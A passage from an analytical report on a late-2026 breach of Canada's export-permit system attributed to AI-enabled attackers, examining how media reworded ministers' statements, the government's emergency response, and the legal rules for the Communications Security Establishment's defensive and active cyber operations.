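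Wilson also reported that the Cyber Centre responded to 3,216 incidents in the 2025–26 fiscal year, up about 26% from 2,561 the year before. That supports the view that attacks were already rising, but the federal fiscal year ends on March 31, so the whole increase came before the public release of ARTEX, the AI attack framework that spread in the autumn. Wilson noted that nobody had published an official count of AI-assisted attacks in Canada. In an IBM survey that Wilson cited, 28% of Canadian organizations that had suffered a breach said it was AI-generated. This figure depends on victims' judgment of how the attackers worked, which even governments found hard to establish.

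Quintet criticized the government's own defences most directly. It cited the Auditor General's October 2025 finding that the agencies protecting much of the federal network had no complete, current list of the equipment they were responsible for. The auditors also found that poor information sharing had delayed the response to another attack, in January 2024. Quintet acknowledged there was no evidence that these gaps had caused the new breach, but argued that the government should be able to say which of them it had fixed.

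This criticism is compatible with Carney's warning and in one respect more useful. Carney had said that officials now have to act much faster, but a department cannot quickly patch a machine it does not know it has, so a good inventory matters more as attackers speed up. Anand's assurance about "robust" measures does not address this problem.

Scott Jones, the chief of the Communications Security Establishment, gave the calmest official account of the danger. "We are not doomed," he told a cyber security conference on December 2, Karadeglija reported. Jones agreed that AI was making attacks easier, but said it was also making defence easier: "Software today is more secure than it was yesterday." He compared disruptions of online services to a highway accident that causes a traffic jam, and said "this is not a crisis" but people would have to get used to them.

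Jones and Carney agree about the direction of the threat, but Carney's forecast left out the defenders' progress, which Jones put first. The highway comparison fits a recruitment site that goes offline for a few days, because traffic moves again once someone clears the road, but it fits the export files poorly. Quintet wrote that restoring the permit system does not get the files back.

Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, focused on international rules. On December 1 Solomon pointed to Carney's proposal for a technology stability board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international body that Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The new board would help countries coordinate how they test advanced AI systems, decide when the systems are safe to release, and report safety incidents. The proposal supports Carney's claim that Canada had been "pushing" for safeguards. The next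 day Carney called the coming six months "essential" for cooperation on AI safety and said Canada had "a lot to bring to the table". In these answers, both men said little about who had exporters' customer lists.

### From "compromised" to "stolen"

Carney spoke only of data being compromised, and the first reports did the same. At 10:39 a.m. on December 1, ABC News carried an Associated Press report with "compromised" in its headline. By 12:24 p.m. the agency had rewritten the story around Defence Minister David McGuinty. The new version, which the Jamaica Gleaner published as *Canada confirms gov't data stolen in cyberattack* (2026), opened with McGuinty saying that data "was stolen".

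McGuinty seems to have been the first minister to speak of theft, but the Associated Press paraphrased him, so "stolen" may be his word or the reporter's. The news agency also reported that officials were still assessing how many people were affected.

Other writers then attributed the word "stolen" to people who had not used it in their published statements. By 5:46 p.m. the Associated Press had added Anand's figure of about 125,000 documents. It reported the two ministers' statements separately, with McGuinty saying data was stolen and Anand saying documents were "affected". SecurityWeek's summary of the story the next day combined the two statements, so that McGuinty appeared to have said the stolen data included all 125,000 documents. Quintet wrote that Anand had said hackers stole the files, although she used the word "affected" in the quoted sentence. On December 5, Trinh attributed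 to Global Affairs Canada an estimate that 4,600 people or businesses "had data stolen".

The number also changed slightly. Anand's "about 125,000" became "more than 125,000" in Caruso-Moro and Niari's headline and "at least 125,000" in Quintet's commentary. These small changes all make the breach sound worse or more certain than the official statement did. The attackers may well have copied every document, but that was still an inference from the public evidence available that week.

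One French-language report erred in the other direction. *Il est difficile d'attribuer un mobile à la cyberattaque du fédéral* (Bronskill, 2026) reported McGuinty's remark on December 2 that "aucun document important" (no important document) had been lost. In the article, the remark comes in a sentence about the closure of the military recruitment portal. The line under the headline leaves out the portal, so a reader who stopped there would think McGuinty meant the whole attack.

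### How certain the AI was

The government had said that the activity on its networks "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools". The word "appears" qualifies both the claim that malicious actors were responsible and the claim that they used AI. Several news organizations kept only part of that caution.

On the morning of December 1, Baxter (2026) wrote for The Canadian Press, in *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase*, that Ottawa had "attributed" the activity to outside hackers using AI, and paraphrased Carney as saying that "AI-driven attacks like the one reported Monday" would become more common. The paraphrase treats the use of AI in this attack as settled. It also narrows Carney's forecast, since he had spoken of a type of threat that would grow because of AI. On December 3, The Canadian Press called the incident an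 "apparent attack", which leaves open whether there was an attack.

In a headline for the technology site BetaKit, Nichols wrote that an "AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached" the export system. The headline moved the word "appears" from the use of AI, which the government was unsure about, to the breach, which Anand had confirmed without qualification.

Other headlines avoided the problem by not mentioning AI, including *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* (Washenko, 2026) and *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (iNFOnews.ca, 2026). The table compares the wording of ten headlines.

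| Report | Date | Word for the loss or intrusion | AI in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | December 1 | "compromised" | Only in Carney's warning |
| Jamaica Gleaner | December 1 | "stolen" | Only in Carney's warning |
| Caruso-Moro | December 1 | "compromised" | None |
| Global News | December 1 | "compromised" | "AI cyberattacks", as fact |
| Nichols | December 1 | "appears to have breached" | "AI-assisted", as fact |
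| Washenko | December 1 | "breached" | None |
| iNFOnews.ca | December 1 | "affected" | None |
| Wilson | December 2 | "exposes" | None |
| Quintet | December 2 | "stolen" | None |
| Trinh | December 5 | "exposed" | "AI Cyberattack", as fact |

Solomon was more careful than some headline writers. He told reporters on December 1 that the government knew about the "uptick in cyberattacks, some of them AI-enabled". The word "some" left open which attacks he meant.

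### The breach and the warning in the coverage

Most of the coverage was about the breach. Of 18 headlines on the incident from December 1 to 5, most of them Canadian, 12 were about the attack, its effects or the government's handling of it, without mentioning Carney's warning about AI. Four of the six that mentioned it were versions of the same Associated Press story. Only Baxter's headline and the one in Claims Journal put the warning first.

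The warning also dropped out of most headlines quickly. It was in five of the 11 headlines from December 1 but only one of the seven from the following days, on SecurityWeek's reprint of the Associated Press report. Anand's figures came out late on December 1 and gave reporters something more concrete to write about. The Canadian Press led with Carney's forecast that morning, but by evening its story on iNFOnews.ca led with the numbers of people and documents affected.

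The midday Associated Press story had a similar balance to the eighteen headlines, which are a small part of the coverage and a crude measure of what articles contain. Of the story's 22 short paragraphs in the Jamaica Gleaner, 12 dealt with the intrusions and the repairs. Eight covered Solomon's remarks, the British plan for AI safeguards and the British prime minister's warnings. Carney's forecast got one paragraph and part of the opening sentence, and no outside expert assessed it.

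## What the Canadian government did in response

On December 1, Carney promised that the government would contact the people and organizations affected by the breach, tighten its defences, and say more later that week about work across federal agencies. Global Affairs Canada notified them within a day. The work on defences was mostly emergency repair, and much of it was under way before Carney spoke. His news conference on December 3 drew more attention for a remark about striking back.

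### Notices to those affected

According to Global Affairs Canada, the government kept this promise almost immediately. The department said on the evening of December 1 that it had directly contacted everyone affected, Caruso-Moro and Niari reported. It repeated this at the end of the week and still put the total at about 4,600 people and organizations, according to Trinh.

The count of 4,600 may leave some people out. An export file names the buyer and the end user as well as the Canadian company that applied for the permit. Anand had told her officials to contact "impacted users", which would normally mean people and companies with accounts in the system. If the 4,600 are all account holders, Ottawa would not have notified the foreign customers named in the documents, who would depend on their Canadian suppliers to tell them. The department has not explained how it reached the figure.

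### Emergency measures

Before the public knew of any breach, Global Affairs Canada had taken the export-permit system offline, added protective measures and put it back into service by November 28. On December 2, McGuinty said that CSE was installing patches and working with domestic and international partners, The Canadian Press reported. The next day, the Cyber Centre said the military recruitment portal had gone offline as a precaution. By December 4, federal cyber officials said they had confirmed no other data breaches, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal cyber agency says export system breach contained to one department* (2026).

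Trinh described the patches as a way to stop the intruder from moving further into the network. Someone who has broken into one server usually looks for flaws in the machines connected to it, which patches can fix. Patching does much less against an intruder who has already stolen a valid password or installed a hidden way back in. To remove that kind of intruder, staff have to change passwords, close suspicious accounts and sometimes rebuild machines from scratch. Officials may well have taken these steps, which are routine after a serious intrusion, but they publicly mentioned only patches, shutdowns and unspecified "protective measures".

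A precautionary shutdown is even more temporary. It keeps attackers away from a website for a few hours or days, but the site comes back as vulnerable as before unless staff make fixes while it is offline.

Carney had promised "additional steps", which could have meant further repairs or longer-term measures. The closest thing to an official explanation came on December 3, when the Cyber Centre said the government would continue to strengthen its defences and would work with partners in other sectors and countries. The statement did not commit any department to new measures.

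### No new law, money or organization

In the statements and news reports published by December 5, the government announced no new law, spending or federal body in response to the breach. Its main policy measures, Bill C-8 and the Treasury Board Secretariat's notice on readiness for frontier AI, came before the disclosure.

The absence of a bill or new funding after five days means little by itself, since both take time to prepare. But some useful steps are quicker. Within days of the attack on its welfare department, Britain's government announced a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and a date for a national cyber plan. Canadian ministers announced nothing similar, though they could have set public deadlines, without new legislation, for fixing the weaknesses the Auditor General had listed for them in October 2025.

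### The December 3 news conference

At his news conference on Thursday, Carney said that the cyber threat had "changed quite dramatically over the last six months", The Canadian Press reported. He cited the speed with which AI can get through cyber defences and a series of recent warnings from large technology companies about the need to protect systems against advanced quantum computers. The autumn's attacks and alerts largely support his point about AI's speed.

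Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly, which would let its owner read encrypted messages and files, including ones copied years earlier.

Carney seems to have mentioned quantum computing as a second reason to hurry, though officials have not suggested that it played any part in the November intrusions. The government was already working on the problem. In an October 2025 notice, the Treasury Board told departments to move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. To do that, a department has to know which of its systems use the encryption being replaced, so an incomplete inventory hinders this work as much as it hinders patching.

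Carney also said that Canada has "very strong cyberdefences". He had promised two days earlier to tighten them, which doesn't contradict the claim, but he gave no way to check it. The evidence from that week is mixed. Although attackers had been active on federal networks for several weeks, the Cyber Centre had found a loss of data in only one system. But that system held sensitive files on the arms trade, and the government had not explained how the attackers got in.

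On Tuesday, Carney said he would later give more detail about what agencies across the government were doing to address the risks. In his reported remarks on Thursday, he discussed the threat and Canada's abilities but did not say which agency was doing what. The public learned more from McGuinty, who described CSE's patching on Wednesday, and from the Cyber Centre's statement.

On retaliation, Carney said that Canada has offensive as well as defensive cyber capabilities and that, "if appropriate, we would use those offensive capabilities". Trinh noted how far the government's language had moved, from warnings and defensive measures on Monday to talk of offensive tactics on Thursday.

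Carney changed only the government's tone on offensive cyber operations. In 2019, Parliament gave the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) the legal power to carry them out, and Carney did not announce a decision to use it. He also could not threaten anyone in particular, because the government had not named an attacker. His words could serve as a general warning to anyone considering an attack on Canada, or as reassurance to Canadians that the government was not helpless. They did not commit him to anything, since he did not explain when an offensive operation would be appropriate.

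### Defensive and active operations

The Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) sets some conditions. It divides CSE's work into five areas, two of which are "defensive" and "active" cyber operations. Active operations are the ones Carney called offensive.

| | Defensive operation | Active operation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To help protect federal systems and information, or others that the defence minister has designated as important to the government | To degrade, disrupt, influence, respond to or interfere with what a foreign person, state, organization or terrorist group can do, intends to do or is doing |
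| Who authorizes it | The defence minister | The defence minister |
| Role of the foreign affairs minister | The defence minister must consult the foreign affairs minister | The foreign affairs minister must request the operation or consent to it |

In a defensive cyber operation, CSE acts outside Canada, for instance by disabling a foreign server that is attacking a Canadian department. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which reviews CSE's activities, described the aim as derailing foreign threats before they reach important federal systems, according to the Saskatoon radio station CKOM. Installing patches and removing malicious software from a federal server belong to another of the five areas, cyber security and information assurance.

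Defensive and active operations can involve the same technical steps, but they differ in purpose. In either kind, CSE may break into a system, install or change software on it, disrupt it, or delete its data, and may do whatever is reasonably necessary to keep its involvement secret. Disabling a server in another country would be defensive if CSE did it to stop an attack on a federal network, but active if CSE did it a month later to weaken the group that ran the server. The foreign affairs minister could block the active operation.

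### How ministers approve an operation

To start the process, Scott Jones, the current chief of CSE, would have to apply in writing to Defence Minister McGuinty and set out the facts that make the operation necessary. McGuinty would then have to make the decision himself.

Before approving any operation, McGuinty would need reasonable grounds to believe that it was reasonable and proportionate, and that Canada could not reasonably achieve its objective by other means. For a defensive operation, he would also have to consult Anand, the foreign affairs minister, but he could proceed over her objections. An active operation would need her request or consent, which she could give orally and confirm in writing afterwards, so this need not cause a long delay. Anand also runs the department that lost the data, which would give her an unusually direct interest in a response, though her role in the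 process is to weigh the consequences for Canada's foreign relations.

The prime minister has no formal part in these steps. When Carney said "we would use," he was describing a decision that legally belongs to two of his ministers, though neither would likely approve a strike on a foreign state without his agreement.

No judge or independent official has to approve a cyber operation in advance. By contrast, when the minister authorizes CSE's intelligence gathering or its cyber security work on other organizations' networks, the authorization normally takes effect only once the Intelligence Commissioner has approved it. Independent scrutiny of cyber operations comes afterwards. An authorization can last up to a year. CSE's chief must report on the results to the minister within 90 days of its expiry, and the minister must give the review agency a copy. If McGuinty had signed a one-year authorization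 on the day of Carney's news conference, the report might not have been due until early March 2028.

Because an authorization can last up to a year and cover whole classes of activity, ministers can approve a type of operation in advance, and CSE can act when an attack comes. Attackers can gain privileged access in under three hours, which may be too little time to prepare a written application and involve two ministers. It is not public whether CSE had such an authorization in November. Approving operations in advance also means ministers give up some control, because they have to judge what is proportionate before they know the details of the attack.

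### The legal limits

CSE must not direct a cyber operation at a Canadian anywhere in the world, at any person in Canada, or at computers and networks located in Canada, whoever is using them. "Canadian" here includes permanent residents and companies incorporated in Canada. CSE also must not infringe the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

These rules matter in practice because attackers often work through rented or hijacked machines in several countries. If the people who took the export files had used a server in Montreal, CSE could not have directed a defensive or active operation against it, but could have helped the police. When CSE assists a law enforcement agency, it has the same powers as that agency and must follow the same rules, including any warrant requirement. CSE can likewise assist the Canadian Armed Forces under the military's own authority.

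CSE also must not cause death or bodily harm, intentionally or through criminal negligence, or wilfully try to obstruct justice or democracy. An operation could cause considerable economic damage without breaking these rules, so the main protection against excess is the minister's judgment of what is proportionate.

An authorization can override other Canadian laws and the laws of foreign states. That protects CSE's staff from prosecution or lawsuits in Canada for acts they reasonably carry out under it. But Canada's Parliament cannot release the country from its obligations to other states, and a government that finds Canadians tampering with computers on its territory may see a violation of its sovereignty. CKOM reported that the review agency had raised this problem in an earlier report, which concluded that CSE needed to explain clearly how its operations comply with international law.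 CSE may have done more on this since. The Government of Canada's version of the Act, current to June 21, 2026, lists the last amendment as August 1, 2019, the day the law took effect, so Parliament wrote the rules several years before anyone had to decide how to respond to an attack carried out mostly by software on its own.

### Why attribution comes first

On December 2, McGuinty told reporters that he was "not in a position to offer any insight" into where the attacks came from. The next day, Carney raised the possibility of an offensive response, which McGuinty would have to authorize as minister. McGuinty may have known more than he could say, but if his answer reflected the state of the investigation, Canada was not yet ready to carry out an active operation against the people responsible.

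Part of the reason is legal, since an active operation has to concern a foreign person, state, organization or terrorist group. CSE therefore has to establish that its target is foreign and be confident that no Canadian is carrying out the attack. A foreign internet address is poor evidence of either, because anyone can rent a server abroad.

Whether a response is proportionate also depends on who the attacker is. Disabling a criminal gang's servers would probably carry little risk of a diplomatic crisis, but doing the same to a Russian or Chinese intelligence agency could bring retaliation, possibly against Canadian systems much more important than a permit website. If the server belonged to a hospital and the attackers had hijacked it, Canada would harm a second victim and do little to the attackers, who could move to another machine. Public frameworks such as ARTEX make these mistakes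 more likely, because many unrelated groups use them and leave the same traces.

A defensive operation can go ahead with less evidence about who the attacker is. CSE can see that a foreign server is attacking a federal network without knowing who operates it, and may be able to justify shutting the server down while the attack continues. CSE would still have to make sure that the server was outside Canada and that the operation was not directed at a Canadian. By December, the export system had been patched and was running again, so this justification would have applied only if the attackers were still trying to get into federal networks.

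It is also unclear what an operation against the export-permit attackers would achieve. CSE has the legal power to delete files from a foreign server, but it could never be sure it had found every copy, so it could not make the documents secret again. More realistic aims would be to disrupt the group's next attack or to deter others. Deterrence works only if the attackers, or others like them, know that Canada is responding, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the operation secret.

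The government can respond without publicly naming the attackers. The evidence has to persuade McGuinty, and also Anand for an active operation, but it can stay classified. McGuinty's caution that CSE might never be able to identify the culprit publicly therefore did not rule out a response. Canadians might not learn of one for years, if at all. CSE must publish an annual report within three months of the end of each fiscal year, so the report covering this period is due by the end of June 2027, but the law does not require it to describe individual operations.

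### What Solomon and McGuinty said about next steps

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, spoke on the morning of December 3 at the INCYBER Forum, a cyber security conference in Ottawa. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Media advisory* (2026) listed his topic as AI, cyber security and digital trust. He also took questions from reporters. His main message was that Canada urgently needs a global safety board for AI, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*. He and Carney have been promoting the idea to other governments as a "global technology stability board".

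The proposed board was not a response to the breach, though the breach gave Solomon a reason to press for it more urgently. The Canadian Press said the board would "regulate AI", which suggests more power than it would probably have. Its model, the Financial Stability Board, agrees on standards and monitors whether countries adopt them, but it cannot impose rules on its members. Each country has to put the standards into its own law. If the new board worked the same way, Canada would still need domestic rules to give its decisions force.

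Carney was vague on December 2 about how Canada would proceed, telling reporters that it would work through "all avenues", including the G7, the G20 and ad hoc coalitions. He thought Canada could contribute its AI expertise, Canadian AI developers such as Cohere, and its experience in making international organizations work. An ad hoc coalition would be the quickest option, because a small group of willing countries could start without the consent of the United States or China. But it would also have the least influence over the companies that build the most powerful models, most of which are in those two countries.

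Solomon's emphasis partly reflects his job, which covers AI and digital innovation but not the security of federal networks. A global board might eventually make powerful models harder for attackers to misuse, but it would not find unpatched servers in federal departments.

McGuinty spoke mainly about the immediate response. In the remarks reported that week, neither he nor Solomon promised a bill on AI or cyber security or said when the government would finish strengthening its own networks.
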